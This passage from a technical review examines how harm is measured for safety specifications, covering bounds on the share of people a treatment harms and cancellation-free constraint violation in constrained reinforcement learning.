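Beckers and colleagues criticise the simple sum of everyone's expected harm, but they think it has some advantages over adding up utilities. In a familiar example, a hospital could kill a healthy passer-by, Billy, and use his organs to save five patients. Maximising expected utility seems to favour killing him. Beckers and colleagues take as the default that everyone continues in their current state of health, and conclude that killing Billy harms him while leaving him alone harms nobody. This conclusion holds only if the five patients die by default. If they stay alive by default, the sum includes harm to all five when the hospital leaves Billy alone.

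One of their objections is that the sum treats one unit of harm to one person as equivalent to one unit to anyone else. Even if that is acceptable, a sum ignores who bears the harm. Suppose two policies each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. We would feel quite differently about them if the people harmed by one were a random sample of the population, while those harmed by the other all came from a poor minority.

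A sum of expected harms also ignores how risk is shared. A policy that is certain to harm one particular person has the same expected harm as one that gives each of n people a 1/n chance of the same harm. People tend to find the first policy more troubling. One response is to apply a weighting function w to each person's probability of harm and add up the results:

w(p₁) + w(p₂) + … + w(pₙ).

If the function reduces small probabilities, the shared risk counts for less than the certain victim.

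Beckers and colleagues use weighting to resolve a puzzle from the philosopher Alastair Norcross. Norcross thinks most people would judge one premature death worse than any number of moderate headaches. He thinks they would also judge it worse for five million people to face a one-in-a-million risk of death from a poisonous gas than for one person to die. But five million people with headaches would each accept a risk of that size by driving to a pharmacy, which suggests that the headaches are worse than the risk. These judgements form a circle. Beckers and colleagues reply that the two risks are different, because people tend to ignore the familiar risk of driving but exaggerate frightening new risks such as the gas.

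This may describe how people react, but it is a doubtful guide for a safety specification. If five million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of death, we should expect five deaths, whether the cause is driving or gas. A weighting function that sets the familiar risk to zero removes those five deaths from the total. Beckers and colleagues accept that policymakers must consider both how people weigh risks and how they should.

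One proposal for dealing with unfair distributions adds a penalty to the total if the average harm in any protected group exceeds the population average by more than a set amount. Drafters must list the protected groups in advance, and the list could include every group of up to five people. Checking all these groups would be easier than it sounds, because the one with the highest average is always the worst-affected person, as a group of one. The rule therefore amounts to a limit on how far anyone's expected harm may exceed the average. But if every available policy breaks the rule, they all incur the same penalty, and the simple sum decides between them.

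### The case for net measures

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, argue that comparisons of gross harm can be inconsistent. They imagine a patient with latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet become active disease. The six possible outcomes range in utility from 1, for death, to 6, for a cure without side effects.

| Option | Possible outcomes (utility) | Expected utility |
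|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die (1), 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2), 1/2 recover with side effects (5) | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (3), 1/6 recover without side effects (6) | 3.5 |

Trials cannot show how the same patient would do under two options, but they do limit what share of patients could do better under one than the other. Between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients do better with strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and the rest do worse. The same range applies to weak antibiotics compared with strong ones. A clinic that switches whenever a new option helps at least as many patients as it harms would therefore move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and then to weak ones. But between 2/3 and 5/6 of patients do worse with weak antibiotics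 than with no treatment, so the same rule would then send the clinic back to no treatment.

Sawant and Stensrud explain that counting patients ignores the size of each harm and benefit. A patient who escapes death counts the same as one who escapes only side effects. Giving harms a higher weight than benefits doesn't solve this, because a small harm still counts the same as a large one. Sawant and Stensrud recommend comparing expected utilities, a net measure they call *interventionist harm*. It gives each option a single number, so it cannot rank the options in a circle. Trials can also estimate it without assumptions about how the same patient would do under two options.

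This consistency depends on the utility scale. Under one alternative scale that Sawant and Stensrud try, strong antibiotics come first and no treatment last. Another reverses this order, although both scales rank the six outcomes in the same way. The net measure also cannot distinguish the two treatments with 80% survival, because it leaves out the information that separates them.

A further argument against giving extra weight to harm comes from an example by Gelman and Mikhaeil, which Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) discuss in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*. People must play Russian roulette with one of two guns, the first of which kills with probability 1/6 and the second with probability 1/7. Out of every 42 players, the first gun would kill 7 and the second 6. If the outcomes are independent, switching to the second gun would save 6 players and kill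 5 others who would have survived. If each harm counts twice as much as a benefit, the switch looks like a mistake, although it lowers every player's risk of death.

Koch and colleagues reply that the same weighting can make sense elsewhere. They apply the numbers to a judge deciding whether to release people before trial or require cash bail. Bail would prevent the rearrest of 6 out of 42 people but cause the rearrest of 5 others. A judge who considers it worse for the state to cause harm than to fail to prevent it may reasonably choose release. This seems a fair defence of the mathematics, but it offers little help to someone writing a safety specification for a case like the roulette one. The argument for a net measure is strong when everyone's risk falls and nobody can know in advance who will lose out.

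The circle is a weaker objection, because a defender of gross harm can reject the premise that the baseline should change with each comparison. If the baseline is always no treatment, each option has one figure for expected harm, and the figures cannot form a circle. The defender can also measure the size of each loss. If outcomes under the different options are independent, weak antibiotics harm more patients than strong antibiotics do, but each loss is smaller, so their expected harm is 1 × 25/36, or about 0.69, compared with 2 × 5/12, or about 0.83, for strong antibiotics.

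Koch and colleagues support this reply with a general result. If the set of options and the utility function are fixed, a score can depend on what would have happened under the other options and still rank every option consistently. Circular rankings appear when each pair of options is treated as a separate problem and the results are combined. However, the ranking of two options may depend on which others are in the set, just as the harm of treatment 1 changes when treatment 2 goes off the market.

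When the default is fixed, the choice of default also has a great deal of influence. The three tuberculosis options have equal expected utility, and the default does no harm relative to itself. For any λ above zero, the harm-penalized utility is therefore highest for whichever of the three the drafters chose as the default.

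## What an average effect reveals about who is harmed

The main result of a medical trial is usually a net figure. If a drug raises the recovery rate from 60% to 70%, it may have helped 10 patients in every 100 and harmed nobody, or helped 40 and harmed 30. The trial results would be the same either way. Statisticians have worked out exactly how much harm is consistent with such results.

### Individual effects and their average

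Suppose each person's outcome is 1 if they succeed, for example by recovering from an illness or finding a job, and 0 if they fail. Let Y(1) be a person's outcome with the treatment and Y(0) their outcome without it. The *individual effect*, Y(1) − Y(0), is 1 for someone who succeeds only with the treatment, −1 for someone who succeeds only without it, and 0 for everyone else.

The *average effect* is the mean of these individual effects. The *fraction negatively affected* is the share of people whose individual effect is −1. If the treatment helps a share b of the population and harms a share h, the average effect is b − h. This is the net benefit, while h is the gross harm, counting each harmed person as one unit. When outcomes are worth 1 or 0 and the default is no treatment, h is also the expected harm as Richens and colleagues define it.

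Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, gives the example of a company that tests a new version of its website. Half of the users click on a link in the old version, and half click on it in the new one. The change may affect nobody, or it may stop everyone who would have clicked and lead everyone else to click. The average effect is zero in both cases, but the fraction of users negatively affected is 0% in the first and 50% in the second. If each user's two outcomes were independent, the fraction would be 25%.

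### Why a perfect trial cannot settle the question

In a randomised trial, researchers assign people to treatment by chance, so the treated and untreated groups are alike on average. The success rate in the treated group then estimates μ1, the rate the whole population would have if everyone were treated. The success rate in the untreated group estimates μ0, the rate if no one were. The average effect is μ1 − μ0.

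The fraction negatively affected depends on how each person's outcome with treatment compares with their outcome without it, and nobody can observe both. If a treated patient dies, the trial cannot show whether that patient would have survived without treatment. A larger trial gives more precise estimates of μ0 and μ1, but no trial of any size records both outcomes for the same person.

*Treatment Effect Risk* (Kallus, 2022) explains that comparing the whole range of outcomes in the two groups does not show who is harmed either. Suppose that well-being scores follow the same bell curve with and without a treatment, with a standard deviation of 1. The treatment harms nobody if everyone keeps the same score, but if each person's two scores are unrelated, the worst-affected 10% lose about 2.5 points on average. The lowest-scoring tenths of the treated and untreated groups have the same distribution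 of scores, but they may contain different kinds of people.

Kallus proves that data can determine the fraction harmed exactly only when, among people with the same observed characteristics, the outcome is certain either with the treatment or without it. For example, if a disease always kills untreated patients, a drug cannot kill anyone who would have survived without it, so the fraction is zero.

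### The sharp bounds

The success rates still limit the fraction. Everyone whom the treatment harms would have succeeded without it, so h cannot exceed μ0. All of them fail with the treatment, so h cannot exceed 1 − μ1 either. For the lower limit, b − h = μ1 − μ0 and b cannot be negative, so h is at least μ0 − μ1. It also cannot be below zero. Together:

max(0, μ0 − μ1) ≤ h ≤ min(μ0, 1 − μ1).

These bounds are *sharp*, which means that every value between them is consistent with the two success rates. With rates of 60% without treatment and 70% with it, the average gain is 10 points, and anywhere from 0% to 30% of people may be worse off. The extremes look like this:

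| For every 100 people | Least harm | Most harm |
|---|---|---|
| Succeed either way | 60 | 30 |
| Succeed only with treatment | 10 | 40 |
| Succeed only without treatment | 0 | 30 |
| Fail either way | 30 | 0 |

In both columns, 60 people succeed without treatment and 70 succeed with it.

The limit h ≤ 1 − μ1 is another case of the argument from total to part. The people who fail with treatment are those it harms plus those who would have failed anyway, and neither group's share can be negative. To prove from success rates alone that a treatment harms at most 5% of people, a verifier would have to show that at most 5% fail with it, or that at most 5% would have succeeded without it. This is realistic when failure is very rare with treatment, but much harder for common outcomes such as unemployment.

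A world model that specified both outcomes for each person would give a single value for h. But researchers could not check that value against trial data, because models with very different values of h can predict the same success rates.

### How subgroups raise the lower bound

Suppose that the same trial recorded age, and that the older and younger halves of the population responded very differently:

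| Group | Success without treatment | Success with treatment | Average effect | Range for the share harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older half | 90% | 50% | −40 points | 40% to 50% |
| Younger half | 30% | 90% | +60 points | 0% to 10% |
| Everyone | 60% | 70% | +10 points | 20% to 30% |

The last range is the average of the two above it. The overall success rates have not changed, but we can now prove that the treatment harms at least a fifth of the population.

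The lower bound rises for the same reason that gross harm rises when a modeller splits a cell. Within each group, the lower bound is the positive part of the net harm. If the two halves form a single group, the younger half's gain of 60 points hides the older half's loss of 40. With X for a person's observed characteristics, and μ0(X) and μ1(X) for the success rates among people who share them, the general bounds are

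E[max(0, μ0(X) − μ1(X))] ≤ h ≤ E[min(μ0(X), 1 − μ1(X))].

In the example, the upper bound stayed the same because the failure rate with treatment was the tighter limit in both halves. The bound falls only if the tighter limit differs between groups.

The width of the range depends on how predictable the outcomes are. In each group, the width equals the smallest of μ0, 1 − μ0, μ1 and 1 − μ1. This is 30% for everyone together, but only 10% in each half. Liang and Wu (2025), in *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning*, prove that a finer division never widens the range, and that four groups are enough to reach the narrowest range that the recorded characteristics allow. These groups sort people by their most predictable outcome, which could be success or failure, with or without treatment.

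Researchers have to estimate the success rates, and small groups give noisy estimates. As with the land-use maps, random errors inflate a sum of positive parts, so the estimated lower bound tends to be too high. Liang and Wu prove that the estimated range is, on average, no wider than the true one. They use separate data to choose the groups, so that the same chance results do not both define a group and measure its effect. Kallus also separates these steps. If his method wrongly guesses which groups lose out, the lower bound is weaker but, in large samples, still holds.

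Other researchers have narrowed the range by making assumptions, but Liang and Wu object that trial data cannot test them. One such assumption is that a person's outcomes with and without treatment are independent, given what the researchers have recorded. For everyone together, this gives 60% × 30% = 18%. If the assumption is applied within each half, the result is the average of 90% × 50% and 30% × 10%, which is 24%. In this case the data on age do refute the simpler version, because 18% is below the proven minimum of 20%. But data on another characteristic could refute the 24% in the same way.

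Subgroups also help policymakers avoid the harm. If only the younger half received the treatment, 90% of the whole population would succeed and at most 5% would be worse off than without it. But Kallus mentions operational, ethical and reputational reasons why an organisation may be unable to treat people differently based on everything it knows about them.

### French job counselling

Kallus applied the bounds to a French trial that Behaghel, Crépon and Gurgand (2014) describe in *Private and Public Provision of Counseling to Job Seekers*. The trial covered 43,977 people who had recently become unemployed. A computer program randomly assigned each person to the standard service, an intensive public programme or an intensive private one. Advisers in the intensive programmes had at most 40 clients, compared with about 120 in the standard service, and met them weekly instead of monthly.

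People could decline the extra help, and 32% of those offered the public programme and 40% of those offered the private one took part. After six months, the public programme had raised the share of its participants who found work by 10.2 percentage points, and the private programme by 4.5 points. Without the programmes, about 20% would have found work. Averaged over everyone who received an offer, the gains were roughly 3.3 points for the public programme and 1.8 for the private one. Behaghel and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the effects of the two offers.

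Kallus asks what would happen if the government replaced the private programme with the public one. The average effect on re-employment within six months would be slightly positive, and the public programme cost about €657 per client, compared with up to €3,947 for the private one. The change would still harm anyone who would have found work within six months with a private adviser but not with a public one.

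Without information about the job seekers, the lower bound on this fraction is zero, as it always is when the average effect is positive. When Kallus added characteristics recorded before the trial, the lower bound rose above zero and stayed there after he allowed for sampling error. The same happened for a change from the standard service to either intensive programme. All three changes would therefore leave some people without a job they would otherwise have found, although each had a favourable average effect.

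The characteristics predicted re-employment rather poorly, so using them narrowed the ranges only somewhat. The positive lower bounds prove that some harm would occur, but the actual fractions could be much larger than those bounds. In *Treatment Effect Risk*, which uses the same trial, Kallus concludes that a small average benefit would negatively affect a substantial part of the population.

Nobody can identify the individuals who would be worse off, for the same reason that nobody can count them exactly. But the lower bound comes entirely from people in groups whose average effect is negative. Researchers can describe these groups by their members' characteristics, and a government could then investigate why they do worse.

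### When outcomes depend on chance

The bounds so far assume that each person has one fixed outcome with treatment and one without, even if nobody knows them. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, drop this assumption. In their models, a patient may have only a probability of recovery under each option, even when the model includes everything that influences the outcome. Given those influences, the outcomes with and without treatment are independent draws.

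Watson and Beckers prove that the bounds do not change if researchers make no further assumptions, but the meaning of harm does. Suppose every patient has a 50% chance of recovery and a pill does nothing. The probability that a patient would recover without the pill and fail to recover with it is 50% × 50%, so the pill "harms" 25% of patients, even though none of them has any reason to avoid it.

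A high upper bound may therefore largely reflect bad luck. The lower bound is more reliable, because it is above zero only if the treatment lowers the success rate in some identifiable group, which means it reduces some people's chances of success. The finding about French job seekers does not depend on whether each person's response is fixed.

Watson and Beckers also show how to lower the upper bound. In their example trial, 49% of patients recover with a drug and 21% without it, so the drug may harm up to 21%. They add an imaginary study in which patients from the same population choose whether to take the drug. Of every 100 patients, 70 take it and 28 of them recover, while 30 decline it and 14 of them recover.

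Combining the studies reveals what would have happened to each group under the other option. The trial implies that 49 of the 100 would recover if all of them took the drug. Since 28 of these are people who choose it, the other 21 must be among the 30 who decline. Similarly, 21 would recover if nobody took the drug, and 14 of these are people who decline it, which leaves 7 among the 70 who choose it. The patients' own choice now works like a recorded characteristic:

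| Group | Recover with drug | Recover without drug | Most that the drug can harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 who choose the drug | 28 | 7 | 7 |
| 30 who decline it | 21 | 14 | 9 |
| All 100 | 49 | 21 | 16 |

The upper bound falls from 21% to 16%. To lower it further, Watson and Beckers assume *stochastic monotonicity*, meaning the drug never reduces any patient's chance of recovery. Under this assumption, if a group's recovery rate is r₁ with the drug and r₀ without it, the share harmed is at most r₀(1 − r₁)/(1 − r₁ + r₀). The bound is therefore about 6 of the 70 patients who choose the drug and 5.5 of the 30 who decline it, or 11.5% of the total.

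The difference matters for a decision rule that gives harm extra weight. Under the harm-penalized utility with λ = 2, a doctor should prescribe the drug only if it helps more than three times as many patients as it harms. Since the average effect is 28 points, the drug meets this condition only if it harms fewer than 14% of patients. The upper bounds of 21% and 16% are too high to establish this, but the bound of 11.5% is low enough to justify prescribing the drug.

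The example is part of a dispute about whether doctors need to consider the fraction of patients harmed. The statisticians Dawid and Senn defend the usual rule of treating whenever the average effect is positive. They object to considering the fraction harmed partly because data rarely determine it. Watson and Beckers reply that a doctor doesn't need the exact fraction, only an upper bound that is low enough.

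The reply is sound, but stochastic monotonicity seems a poor basis for a safety guarantee. It assumes from the start that the drug does not reduce anyone's chances, which would make the remaining 11.5% entirely bad luck. Data can sometimes refute this assumption but cannot confirm it. The fall from 21% to 16% is more useful here because it needs no such assumption, only a second study of the same population.

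### Harm and repayment in one person

Even a perfect record of who ends up worse off can omit harm, because an action may affect one person in several ways. In the theft example from Richens and colleagues, Eve's gift repays Bob for what Alice stole, so the total harm is zero.

Richens and colleagues use *path-specific harm* to measure the harm from the theft separately. Suppose Alice took $100. They hold Eve's gift at its actual value of $100 and ask how much Bob would have had without the theft. He would have had $100 more, so the direct harm is $100. The path through Eve benefits him by $100, which cancels the harm in the total.

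The formula doesn't determine which paths should count. In another example from Richens and colleagues, Alice steals $1 from Bob just before a more skilful thief would have taken $2. Her theft leaves him $1 better off overall but directly harms him by $1, and they think the direct harm matters here. They compare this with a case where Alice shoots Bob to spare him death by torture. The causal structure is the same, but they consider the total effect more relevant in that case. The drafters of a specification would have to make such judgements in advance.

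*Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to whole populations. A cancer drug, for example, can act directly on a tumour and indirectly through its toxicity. Each patient then has three potential outcomes: the first without the drug, the second with the drug but with toxicity held at its untreated level, and the third with the drug and all its toxicity. The *direct* fraction negatively affected is the share of patients whose second outcome is worse than their first. The *indirect* fraction is the share whose third outcome is worse than their second, and the *total* fraction is the share whose third is worse than their first.

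Their simplest example has two groups of equal size, with 1 for a good outcome and 0 for a bad one:

| Group | Without treatment | Direct effect only | Full effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Group 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The direct path harms everyone in group 1 and the indirect path harms everyone in group 2, so each path harms half the population. But no one's overall outcome changes, so the total fraction harmed is zero. A limit on the total fraction, however strict, therefore does not limit the harm along either path.

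The fractions do not add up because each one counts the people whose outcome got worse. Someone in group 1 has a direct change of −1 and an indirect change of +1. These changes add up to zero, and the averages also add up to zero. But the direct fraction counts this person as harmed, and the benefit along the indirect path does not reduce that count. In a simulation by Yan and colleagues, the average direct effect of 1.15 and the average indirect effect of 0.07 add up to the total of 1.22, but the fractions negatively affected are 41% for the direct path, 22% for the indirect path and 22% in total.

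Limiting the fraction of people harmed on each path does limit the total fraction harmed. Anyone who ends up worse off must have got worse on at least one of the two steps, so the total fraction is at most the direct fraction plus the indirect one. A specification that limits each path to 2% therefore limits the total to 4%.

Yan and colleagues also use thresholds to derive bounds for outcomes on a continuous scale. If 50% of people score below 10 with a treatment and only 30% do without it, at least 20% must score below 10 with the treatment but 10 or above without it. They get the best lower bound by choosing the threshold with the largest such difference, separately for people with different characteristics.

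Yan and colleagues applied the method to Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment that offered low-income families vouchers to move to less poor neighbourhoods. Earlier studies had found that the programme improved adults' mental health on average. Yan and colleagues took neighbourhood poverty as the indirect path and psychological distress as the outcome. They estimate that between 32% and 46% of adults became more distressed through other channels, and at least 27% after allowing for sampling error. For the path through neighbourhood poverty, the range is 4% to 94%, which is almost uninformative.

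The 27% figure warrants caution. The experiment assigned vouchers at random, but families' exposure to poverty also depended on where they chose to live. Separating the paths therefore requires assuming that the researchers adjusted for everything that affects both neighbourhood poverty and distress. The count also includes any increase in distress, however small.

The estimates are also surprisingly precise. Yan and colleagues put the total fraction of adults between 34% and 48%, a range of only about 14 percentage points. Such a narrow range requires distress to differ greatly between people with similar backgrounds who were and were not offered a voucher. An offer seems unlikely to make that much difference, so the result is worth checking with a simpler method.

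## Safe periods that pay for unsafe ones

If a hospital limits only its average number of infections per month, a month with few infections can offset a month with many. The same can happen while an AI system learns, if a safety rule limits only the average harm over the whole learning period. The parts here are periods of time. Researchers have studied this problem closely in *constrained reinforcement learning*, the branch of safe reinforcement learning that limits expected harm.

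Such a system usually learns in *episodes*, each of which might be one drone flight. At the start of an episode it chooses a policy, follows it for a fixed number of steps, and uses the results to choose the next one. It has to find out what the actions cost and where they lead by trying them. The standard mathematical model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP).

### Two ways to add up violations

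Let cₜ be the expected cost of the policy in episode t, and let B be the limit. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, distinguish two totals over T episodes. The signed violation is

(c₁ − B) + (c₂ − B) + … + (c_T − B),

and the *cancellation-free violation*, which many papers call strong violation, is

(c₁ − B)⁺ + (c₂ − B)⁺ + … + (c_T − B)⁺.

Suppose the excess alternates between +ε and −ε over T episodes. The signed violation never exceeds ε, but the cancellation-free violation is εT/2. With ε = 0.1 and T = 10,000, the signed violation is at most 0.1 and the cancellation-free violation is 500.

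The costs are never negative, but the formula produces negative terms by subtracting the limit, just as subtracting a baseline produced negative changes in harm. A signed violation of at most zero is the same as a total cost of at most T × B. The argument from total to part therefore still applies, but it only limits the cost of each episode to T × B. With a limit of B = 5 and T = 1,000 episodes, a single episode could cost up to 5,000.

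Reward has a similar problem. *Regret* is the reward a system loses by not following the best safe policy from the start. A policy that breaks the limit can earn more than the best safe policy, which makes its regret negative. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) point out in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that a system could therefore have zero signed regret and still be unsafe in every second episode.

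Whether such offsets matter depends on what is being limited. An advertiser with a monthly budget can overspend on Monday and save on Tuesday. But Müller and colleagues note that driving too cautiously in one episode doesn't make up for crashing into a wall in the previous one. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, give the example of automated anaesthesia, where even a few severe breaches may do irreversible harm.

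Some methods build up slack on purpose. Efroni and colleagues describe "conservative exploration", in which a system must perform about as well overall as an existing policy. The system follows that policy for a while to build up slack, then uses the slack to experiment.

### How a penalty weight makes the policy swing

Most practical methods turn the limit into a penalty. They choose a policy that scores well on reward minus a weight times cost. The weight rises after a policy whose cost exceeds the limit and falls, though never below zero, after one whose cost is under it. Methods that update the policy and the weight together are called *primal–dual* because the policy is the primal variable and the weight is the dual variable.

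For example, a delivery robot can take a fast route with a reward of 10 and a cost of 8, or a slow route with a reward of 6 and a cost of 2. The limit on expected cost is 5. The best safe policy takes each route half the time, for an expected cost of 5 and an expected reward of 8.

Suppose the robot knows these figures and always takes the route with the higher score. The weight starts at zero, and after each trip it changes by 0.1 times the excess cost. The routes have equal scores at a weight of 2/3. The robot takes the fast route below that weight and the slow one above it.

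| Episode | Weight | Route | Excess cost | Signed total | Cancellation-free total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | fast | +3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | fast | +3 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.6 | fast | +3 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 0.9 | slow | −3 | 6 | 9 |
| 5 | 0.6 | fast | +3 | 9 | 12 |
| 6 | 0.9 | slow | −3 | 6 | 12 |

From then on the robot alternates. After 1,000 episodes the signed violation is 6, and the cancellation-free violation is 1,503.

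Each update adds 0.1 times the excess to the weight, so the weight is always 0.1 times the signed total so far. The weight never exceeds 0.9, so the signed total never exceeds 9. This argument does not limit the positive parts.

Smaller updates don't help. If the weight changes by only 0.01 times the excess, the robot takes the fast route 23 times before it first switches. It then alternates as before, going 3 units over the limit on every second trip.

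In a full primal–dual method, the policy also changes gradually, because each update multiplies the probability of an action by a factor that grows with the action's score. This smooths the swings but doesn't remove them. The weight keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, so it is too high when the cost returns to the limit, and it then pushes the cost well below it. The weight falls while the cost is low, and the cycle starts again.

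The theory therefore guarantees only the average of all the policies. If someone picks one of the robot's 1,000 policies at random, the expected cost is 5.006 and the expected reward is 8.004, almost the same as for the best safe policy. The last policy always takes the slow route, with a reward of only 6. If training had stopped one episode earlier, the last policy would have taken the fast route, with a cost of 8.

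Müller and colleagues observed the same behaviour in simulations. They generated a small random problem with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, in which the rewarding actions tended to break the constraint. The standard primal–dual method kept breaking the constraint however long it ran. A higher learning rate made it swing faster, but no learning rate made the swings smaller. Yet the standard method did better on the signed measures than the corrected version they proposed.

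### From the open question to near-constant violation

Efroni and colleagues analysed four algorithms. Two of them solve a linear program in each episode to optimise over all policies at once, and assume that every uncertain cost takes the lowest value plausible given the data. The best safe policy therefore remains among the candidates, and the chosen policy can exceed the limit by no more than the error in the estimates. These errors shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√t, which sums to about 2√T over T episodes. Efroni and colleagues proved that the cancellation-free violation grows no faster than √T, apart from constants and logarithmic factors, so the average violation per episode approaches zero.

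However, the linear program needs at least one variable for every combination of state, action and step, so a problem with 10,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps needs at least 10 million variables. The other two algorithms use penalty weights and need much less computation, but Efroni and colleagues could bound only their signed violation. They suspected that the gap came from the algorithms themselves rather than from a weakness in the proof, and left open whether penalty methods could do better.

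*Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gave a partial answer. Its method achieves √T regret without cancellation, but it must first repeatedly run a policy that satisfies the constraint by a margin. Müller and colleagues add that it is less computationally efficient than primal–dual methods.

Müller and colleagues then found the first efficient primal–dual algorithm with a cancellation-free guarantee. They add two terms that damp the swings. One rewards the policy for staying partly random, so that a small change in the weight shifts the robot's chance of taking each route slightly and doesn't flip its choice. The other pulls the weight towards zero. With a step size η and a damping strength τ, the update becomes

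new weight = (1 − ητ) × old weight + η × (cost − limit).

The weight stops moving when cost − limit = τ × weight. For the robot, the weight settles near 2/3, so the cost permanently exceeds the limit by about 2τ/3. A larger τ stops the swings sooner but leaves a larger excess. Müller and colleagues therefore use a smaller τ when they plan for more episodes, and prove that violation and regret both grow no faster than T^0.93.

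That rate is very slow. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on the average violation per episode is still 0.38 after a million episodes, and takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ episodes to fall to 0.1. Müller and colleagues found that the parameter values from their proof were too pessimistic for practical use, and chose others by experiment for their simulations.

*Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) improved the rate to √T by using a weight with only two settings. The weight is set to its maximum if a lenient estimate puts the current policy's cost above the limit, and to zero otherwise. The maximum is high enough that no unsafe policy can score better than the best safe one.

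In the delivery robot example, the best safe policy has a reward of 8. The fast route earns 10 and the slow route earns 6, so their shortfalls are −2 and 2, which cancel when the robot alternates. With a maximum weight of 1, the fast route scores 10 − 3 = 7 and the slow route still scores 6. The shortfalls are now 1 and 2, both positive, so they can't cancel. The method of Stradi and colleagues makes every term in the sum nonnegative, apart from estimation errors, so a bound on the sum also limits each term. Setting the maximum weight requires knowing how far within the safety limit the safest policy stays.

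*An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) needs a policy that satisfies the constraint in every episode, but not with room to spare. An adversary may change the costs each episode, as long as the system sees all of that episode's costs afterwards. The algorithm's weight rises after each violation and never falls, so safe episodes don't offset unsafe ones. The violation, counted without cancellation, again grows no faster than √T, although the regret bound is still signed.

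A bound on cancellation-free violation also bounds the number of unsafe episodes, just as the bound on total harm did for badly affected districts. If the violation is at most V, at most V/ε episodes can exceed the limit by ε or more. For T = 1,000,000 episodes and ε = 0.1, V = √T gives a maximum of 10,000 episodes, or 1%. V = T^0.93 gives 3.8 million, which is more than the total number of episodes and so does not restrict how many can be unsafe.

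Even with the √T bound, the last policy may be one of the unsafe 1%, which matters if an engineer plans to deploy it. To address this, Zuo, Wang and He lower the cost limit by a safety margin m during training, so the excess over the original limit settles at τ × weight − m, which is zero or less if m is large enough. The margin also has to cover the errors from learning. Earlier methods used margins whose total covered the total error, but this lets slack in one episode offset an excess in another. Zuo and colleagues instead make the margin shrink no faster than the errors, so that it eventually covers them in every episode.

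With this margin, the cancellation-free violation stays nearly constant as T grows, and the last policy becomes safe. However, the margin reduces reward. It shrinks in proportion to t^(−1/6), so after a million episodes it is still a tenth of its initial size, and the regret can grow as fast as T^(5/6).

The constant may be enormous, because the bound allows the worst possible violation in every episode of an initial phase whose length grows with (H³C)³. Here H is the number of steps per episode and C depends on the problem. With H = 5 and C = 1, (H³C)³ is already about two million.

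Zuo and colleagues tested the algorithm on random problems with 20 states. Its violation stayed near zero, while the violations of two older methods kept growing. When the limit was fixed, the algorithm had slightly more regret than one of the older methods. But Zuo and colleagues multiplied the margin by 10⁻⁵ to make the algorithm less conservative, so the experiments support the design but not the guarantee.

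### Safety in every episode

None of these methods rules out violations during learning. Müller and colleagues explain that doing so would require further assumptions, because without prior information about an action, the only way to discover that it is unsafe is to try it.

If the system starts with a policy known to be safe, it can avoid violations altogether. In *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) assume a known policy that satisfies the constraint with a margin ξ. Their algorithm runs this policy whenever its estimates of the policy's safety are too uncertain. Otherwise it looks for the policy with the highest plausible reward among those that satisfy the constraint even under pessimistic estimates. In a simplified version of the problem, they prove that the number of times the algorithm runs the known policy grows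 only logarithmically.

With high probability, every policy that Kitamura and colleagues' algorithm runs is safe. No safe policy earns more than the best safe policy, so the regret has no negative terms either. The main part of the regret bound grows as √T/ξ, so halving the margin ξ doubles it. Earlier algorithms achieved this for problems with few states. Kitamura and colleagues extend it to problems with very many states, provided that rewards, costs and transitions have a particular linear structure and there is only one constraint.

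Leaving out constants and logarithms, the guarantees compare as follows.

| Method | Cancellation-free violation | Regret | Policy the method requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues | T^0.93 | T^0.93 | one with room to spare must exist |
| Stradi and colleagues | √T | √T | one with room to spare must exist |
| Zhu and colleagues | √T | √T (signed) | one that meets the limit must exist |
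| Zuo, Wang and He | nearly constant | T^(5/6) | one with room to spare must exist |
| Kitamura and colleagues | zero | √T | one with room to spare must be known |

The last row is the most attractive for a safety guarantee, but its assumption is the hardest to meet. A warehouse robot can stay safe by standing still, but an aircraft in flight has no safe policy that simple.

### A weight that carries no slack forward

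*Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh, 2026) removes the cause of the swings more directly, in a simpler setting called a contextual bandit. In each round, the system receives information about the situation (the *context*) and picks one of a few actions. Its choice doesn't affect later contexts. This setting suits a supervisor that picks one of several ready-made controllers before each flight.

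Their algorithm computes a new weight in each round from its current estimates of the losses and costs. If the estimated cost is within the budget without any penalty, the weight is zero. Otherwise the algorithm searches for the smallest weight that brings the estimated cost down to the budget, up to a fixed maximum. If increasing the weight makes the estimated cost jump from above the budget to below it, the algorithm mixes the policies on either side of the jump so that the estimated cost equals the budget. For the delivery robot, it would set the weight to 2/3 in the first episode and take each route half the time. Low-cost rounds in the past don't lower the weight, so they can't offset a high-cost one.

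With K actions, an action whose score is worse than the best by g has probability 1/(K + γg), and the best action gets the remaining probability. A larger γ means less experimenting. This rule comes from SquareCB, which can use any standard regression method to estimate the losses and costs.

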